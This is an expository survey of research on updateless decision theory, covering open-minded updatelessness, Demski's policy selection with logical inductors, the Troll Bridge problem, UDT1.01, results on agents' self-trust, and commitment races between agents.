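An updateless agent's decisions are only as good as the prior it starts from, which may leave out something important. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) shows this with a game of chicken. Alice faces a driver who can predict her. A normal driver swerves if he foresees that she will drive straight whatever he does, and she gets 0. If he foresees that she would swerve, he drives straight and she gets −1. A crazy driver always drives straight, and a crash gives her −10. If *p* is the probability that the driver is crazy, never swerving is worth −10*p* to Alice, so she should be willing to swerve if *p* is above one tenth.

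Suppose Alice has never considered that the other driver might be crazy. She plans to drive straight, then sees him driving straight too. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to the plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had if it had known of the possibility, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If Alice decides that her prior probability of the driver being crazy should have been one half, never swerving is worth −5, so she swerves.

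A normal driver can exploit this by driving straight, which makes Alice think of crazy drivers. She then gets −1, where a stubborn Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues considered a version of open-mindedness that can't be exploited this way, but preferred the exploitable one because it follows the policy that Alice's better-informed prior recommends. They left open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values.

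Demski took up the idea in August 2024, arguing that UDT can also fail to learn when its prior includes too much. If the prior gives a 50 per cent chance to a world where lizards richly reward agents for updating, a UDT agent might refuse every counterfactual mugging for the sake of that reward, even though it knows it is on Earth, where there are no such lizards. One commenter replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have similar trouble, and that one might avoid apples all its life because its prior includes a god who rewards this after death. Demski thought UDT was worse off, because it can't dismiss the lizards just by learning that it is on Earth.

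The LessWrong page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. One of Demski's examples treats the two outcomes of a counterfactual mugging as parties to a bargain. The agent starts with $500, and Omega asks for $100 five times, using the same coin toss each time. An agent that maximises its average winnings pays every time and ends up with nothing if it loses the toss or $50,500 if it wins. An agent that maximises the product of the two final sums, as in the economist John Nash's bargaining solution, pays twice and ends up with $300 or $20,500.

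The usual objection to any such compromise is that an agent that expects to update will want to commit itself beforehand. Demski replied that this assumes the agent trusts its prior, and that nobody had proved that UDT agents would choose to stay UDT agents. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched results of that kind for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science, was more critical in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). Wyeth thinks that priors that don't capture something about reality are just mistaken beliefs. Extending updatelessness to mathematics makes this worse, because an agent could follow a bad strategy forever after a single early mistake about maths.

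Wyeth's alternative starts from evidential decision theory, which rates an option by how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned that it had chosen that option. The agent uses everything it knows now to choose a policy for the future, and doesn't try to honour commitments that an earlier self might have made. It should do well on Newcomb-like problems that it sees coming. It treats mathematics much as Dai's UDT2 does, since UDT2 also chooses its program using what it has worked out so far. They treat observations differently, because UDT2 still counts worlds that its input has ruled out. Wyeth conceded that an agent free to rewrite itself from the moment of its creation might still commit itself while it knew almost nothing.

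## How early the policy should be chosen

A UDT2 agent stops thinking when its math intuition module rates some program above "keep thinking". Whether it stops at a good moment depends on how good the module's early beliefs are. Nobody could assess that in 2011, because nobody had specified the module, and a serious candidate for it didn't appear until 2016.

### Beliefs as market prices

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described the logical inductor, a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them step by step. It works like a market in which a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The traders are programs with limited computing time, and the logical inductor sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

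Suppose the market kept charging 20 cents for "this digit of pi is a 7", for one distant digit after another. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader could sell these shares forever and make an average of 10 cents on each. To prevent this, the price has to settle near 10 cents for digits that nobody has had time to compute. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues more generally that if prices never reflect a pattern that an efficient program can find, a trader can use the pattern to exploit the market. Traders can still win for a while, so the guarantee is about the long run.

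### Demski's policy selection

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) uses a logical inductor to formalize a choice like UDT2's. The agent has *n* steps of thinking. It chooses a policy after a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*), then keeps thinking until step *n* and uses its final beliefs as the policy specifies. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm, for example, an agent with a million steps would choose its policy after about 20.

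Let P_n be the inductor's beliefs after *n* steps, and let *m* = *f*(*n*). The best policy and the resulting action are

$$\text{best}_n=\arg\max_{p\,\in\,\Pi_n}\ \mathbb{E}_m\big(U(x)\mid f(x)=m,\ \text{policy}(x)=p\big)$$

$$A(n)=\text{policy}_n(P_n)$$

Π_n is a set of programs that each take P_n and return an action. E_m is the expected value according to the beliefs at step *m*. The formula uses *x* instead of *n* because the market at step *m* may not yet trade statements that mention a number as large as *n*. The agent considers how a policy would do in some problem whose early stage falls at step *m*.

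Policy_n is usually best_n, but occasionally the agent explores by picking a policy at random. Without exploration, an agent offered a choice of 5 or 10 dollars might believe that taking the 10 would cost it 10, so it would never take the 10 and learn that it was wrong. The set of policies Π_n also has to grow slowly, because with too many policies to rate, the top-rated one would tend to be one the market had overrated. If the set grows slowly enough, a trader can profit from any regular overrating by betting against all the policies near the top, which corrects the prices.

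In Agent Simulates Predictor, Demski's predictor has *g*(*n*) steps, fewer than the agent's *n*. It might fill the closed box if it is at least 95 per cent sure that the agent will take only that box. Suppose *f*(*n*) is 20, *g*(*n*) is 1,000 and *n* is a million:

1. At step 20, the agent doesn't know what the predictor will do, but expects it to respond to the policy. One-boxing has the higher expected value, so the agent chooses a one-boxing policy.
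2. Within its 1,000 steps, the predictor can reproduce the agent's choice of policy. It fills the box.
3. By step one million, the agent can see exactly what the predictor did. Its policy still takes only the closed box.

An agent could get about 50 dollars more by taking both boxes just under 5 per cent of the time. If the predictor instead filled the box in proportion to its confidence, each percentage point of two-boxing would gain the agent 10 dollars but cost it 10,000, so it would always one-box.

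The agent also pays in counterfactual mugging with a logical coin if the digit is too hard to compute by step *f*(*n*). If the digit can be computed by then, the agent already knows it when it chooses a policy. With a slower-growing *f*, the agent would pay in more of these cases but take longer to arrive at sensible policies.

Sometimes no choice of *f* is early enough. Demski imagined a creator who runs an agent only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it picks its policy before it has worked out that it exists, it will plant them. But if it knows from the start that it exists, through its axioms or sense data, it can't pick a policy before knowing this.

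Paul Christiano commented that policy selection seemed "very close to UDT2", and asked whether it solved any problem that UDT2 got wrong. Demski didn't think so, but listed two differences. Policy selection has a precise definition, and it is only "mostly updateless", to a degree set by *f*, whereas UDT2 is totally updateless. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski instead described UDT2 as a theory that "dynamically decides" how long to think about the best policy. The later description fits Dai's text better. It also makes the two theories more alike, because a policy-selection agent can choose the policy of thinking for longer before it really commits.

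### Troll Bridge

Demski thought policy selection fails a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 if it stays where it is and 10 if it crosses a bridge safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if the agent crosses while exploring. The agent should therefore cross whenever it isn't exploring. Demski sketched a proof that it will eventually refuse:

1. Suppose that by step *f*(*n*) the agent has a proof that crossing gives 0.
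2. It then rates crossing below staying, so best_n doesn't cross.
3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that *if* it has a proof that crossing gives 0, then crossing does give 0.
5. Löb's theorem states that a system able to prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. So the agent proves that crossing gives 0, and stays where it is.

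From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time. Its experience seems to confirm the proof. A slower *f* only delays this, because any *f* that keeps growing eventually gives the agent enough time to find the proof.

Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and Christiano didn't believe it. Step 2 works only if the market's early beliefs already agree with what the agent has proved. Christiano suggested considering a trader who starts with 90 per cent of the money and really wants to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 100 per cent as soon as a proof appears, that trader loses all its money at once. If prices instead rise to 100 per cent quickly but not instantly, Demski expected much the same result but could see how the proof might fail.

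### Too early or too late

Even where policy selection works, someone has to choose *f* so that the agent picks its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns facts it would do better to ignore. Demski had no principled way to find that point and called the method "a dirty hack", though one that solved more problems than any other known hack.

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018) describes a related agent with the same difficulty. The agent in effect chooses a program at step *k* and runs it at step *n*. *k* has to be smaller than the number of steps available to the weakest predictor, and somebody has to give the agent that number. Its author wanted to remove this requirement, and later found major flaws in the construction.

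A UDT2 agent chooses its own stopping time, but it still needs good early beliefs. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski pointed out that these beliefs must at least be good enough for the agent to recognize how bad they are, so that it doesn't pick a policy too soon. Logical induction has almost no guarantees about beliefs at short times. Suppose that at the first interrupt in Newcomb's problem, a UDT2 agent's module mistakenly assigns a value of two million dollars to "take both boxes" and one million to "keep thinking". The agent then becomes the two-boxing program, and the module never corrects the mistake.

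The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent could look for muggings and simulated predictors at the start, and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the inductor's initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough for the agent to recognise them.

Ngo proposed adding a still earlier stage, in which the agent would run its inductor to step *f*(*f*(*n*)) and use those beliefs to decide how the beliefs at step *f*(*n*) should choose a policy. With a million steps and the logarithm from before, the beliefs at about step four would decide how the beliefs at about step 20 choose the policy. Soto, who had tried something similar with Demski, agreed that extra stages can help in particular cases. Each stage adds protection against harmful knowledge, but it also gives more power to a very ignorant version of the agent, which may make silly decisions. Soto thought that no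 general solution exists, because an agent can know exactly which information to use only if it has already thought about it at length, and so learned too much, or if it started with the right prior by luck.

Demski preferred to look for a method that respects human intuitions about what to ignore. If an AI ignores too much of what it knows, it might hand control to beings that people don't think exist. If it ignores too little, it might miss chances to cooperate with agents elsewhere in the multiverse that reason as it does.

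Yudkowsky questioned this framing in a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He argued that an updateless agent doesn't need to stay ignorant, since it can learn anything and then respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self still has to decide which later actions should depend on which later information. More dependence lets the agent respond better to some situations, but can also let others exploit it. Agents with different priors will make this tradeoff differently, and no rule independent of their beliefs can settle it.

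### When waiting is safe

Diffractor's 2024 posts on UDT1.01 examine when an agent loses nothing by putting off a decision. Usually, an agent that waits can choose whichever action then looks best, so waiting should be at least as good as choosing now. Suppose one of two doors hides 10 dollars and the agent can work out which. It expects 5 dollars if it chooses now, but gets 10 if it thinks first.

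The argument needs a condition for every action *A* that the agent might take:

$$EU_{\text{now}}(\text{decide now on }A)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big[EU_{\text{later}}(A)\mid\text{defer}\big]$$

The argument assumes that deciding on *A* now looks no better to the agent than it expects *A* to look later if it waits. Diffractor called this the argument's most dubious assumption and gave two cases where it fails.

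The agent should choose its policy early in two kinds of cases. In the first, a fairly dumb opponent can see a commitment the agent makes now but can't predict what the agent will do after more thought. Agent Simulates Predictor is like this, since one-boxing looks better now than the agent can expect it to look after waiting. In the second, the agent expects its later self to misjudge the consequences of its actions. Otherwise, the agent should keep thinking.

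UDT1.01 adds a correction for early commitments that have effects of their own, which the later self would overlook. To judge how an action affects other possible outcomes, the agent uses the beliefs of its latest past self that didn't yet know which outcome would occur. It uses that self because more recent ones would disregard the possibilities they had ruled out, while earlier ones would rather have left the decision to a better-informed later self.

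In a counterfactual mugging, the agent would therefore consult its past self from just before it learned the result of the toss, which knew everything else the agent had learned by then. The agent might also abandon a commitment that made sense when one life was at stake if it later finds that the whole world is at stake. Diffractor was still somewhat confused about when to defer to a past self, and hadn't yet managed to incorporate a logical inductor into UDT1.01.

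### Better early beliefs

How early an agent chooses its policy would matter much less if its early self knew how to make good use of whatever it might learn. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues discuss what this would require, after proving some results about agents that have no reason to rewrite themselves.

Their simplest theorem is that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The proof replaces each self-modification with an action that looks the same from outside, and adds to the policy the behaviour that the self-modification would have produced. The new policy behaves the same way, so by assumption it is worth just as much. The same conclusion holds for UDT1 under stronger assumptions, some of which rule out coordination failures like that of the numbered copies.

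These theorems don't help an agent decide how long to think. They assume that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its utility, and the formalism has no explicit notion of time. They don't cover Dai's deadline problem, where Omega ignores any answer that comes after tick 10^100, unless the timing of an answer counts as part of the agent's behaviour.

The authors' ideas about limited computation are conjectures. They start from the fact that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and ask how a bad prior could do less harm. Their example is a counterfactual mugging for smaller sums, 10 dollars against 100, with a coin of unknown bias. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. What it should do depends on how Omega predicts it:

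- If Omega considers what the agent would do after seeing these particular practice tosses, the agent should use them too. It should pay if the chance of heads, the result on which Omega asks for money, is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses the chance is 11/12, so it should refuse.
- If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay. Paying after a given set of tosses then adds 50 dollars to its expected winnings for every 10 dollars, at most, that it costs.

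A UDT1.1 agent gets both versions right from a single prior, without anyone telling it when to start ignoring evidence. Demski and colleagues want an agent to handle the results of computation in the same way, acting as if it had updated on them whenever that is to its advantage.

One obstacle is that thinking changes all of an agent's beliefs rather than giving it a separate observation, so a policy would have to specify an action for every possible set of beliefs. But a logical inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many statements at any step, and a statement listing all those probabilities is far too long to be among them. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can reason about such statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this inductor, with some further constraints, would allow a version of UDT1 for agents with limited computation.

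### Races to commit

An agent that chooses its policy early can gain an advantage over agents that wait and react, as a driver who never swerves does in the game of chicken. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argued that an updateless agent always wants the option of moving first, because it loses nothing by deciding early if it can decide to wait.

If two such agents meet, each tries to commit before the other does, and before learning anything about what the other will do. Demski called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". If both drivers commit to going straight, they crash. Choosing a policy that covers every eventuality is also harder than choosing a single action, so the agents must make a more complicated decision with less time to think.

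Demski doubted that agents can cooperate reliably without learning about each other. Even FairBot, a simple program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, behaves as if it had learned from earlier rounds. It resembles a repeated-game strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, then never cooperates again. An updateless agent that refuses to observe the other agent has nothing to learn from. Two agents also can't solve the problem by each returning to a state of ignorance, since they have no reason to be ignorant of the same things.

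One commenter thought that other agents couldn't exploit an agent for thinking more. In a game of chicken, if a clever driver became reckless to make the agent swerve, the agent could crash deliberately, and a driver who foresaw this wouldn't try it. The commenter offered a formal version of UDT meant to behave this way. In reply, another participant imagined being a human playing chicken against that agent, which had vastly more computing power. The human wouldn't swerve, because the agent would simulate the human's decision and conclude that it should swerve itself. Thinking longer can also make an agent too hard to predict, and so miss a chance to cooperate.

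Dai largely agreed with Demski about what UDT recommends, but drew a different lesson. Any decision theory might have flaws that other agents could exploit, including in how quickly and cleverly an agent using it makes commitments. Dai thought it could be dangerous to put superhuman amounts of computation into anything except philosophy until that philosophical work supports doing so. An AI that followed this advice would look for better decision theories before using any of them for large decisions. It would also commit late, which is a disadvantage if others are racing to commit first.

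To stop the race, a commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggested that agents should always use what they have computed but remain updateless about what they observe. This would never discourage clear thinking, and the commenter accepted that such agents would occasionally lose in a counterfactual mugging that uses a logical coin. Soto replied that other agents may not show the same restraint and might make commitments early, while their beliefs still differ widely.

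Greater intelligence may not help much either. Soto compared coordination with trying to beat a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as one improves. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share for themselves.

In 2023, Dai included commitment races in a list of seven major open problems in decision theory, and added that it wasn't clear how to make logical updatelessness work. By then Dai had mostly moved on to studying how philosophy makes progress, and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. One researcher replied that the problems were less open than Dai thought. In the researcher's unfinished theory, agents first demand their best possible outcome, then gradually lower their demands until some group of them can get what it asks for. Two agents that lower their demands at about the same pace reach an efficient outcome,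 but if one is much slower, they may both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open.

Nesov was a little more hopeful about UDT2 in the 2024 discussion with Ngo. Agents in a race want to decide early, but they must also be able to compute their policies, and others must be able to anticipate those policies to coordinate with them. Nesov thought this gave agents a reason to decide using only modestly less knowledge than they have, and to apply the resulting policy only to the medium-term future. UDT1.1 can't find such a balance, but Nesov thought that something "UDT2-shaped" might.
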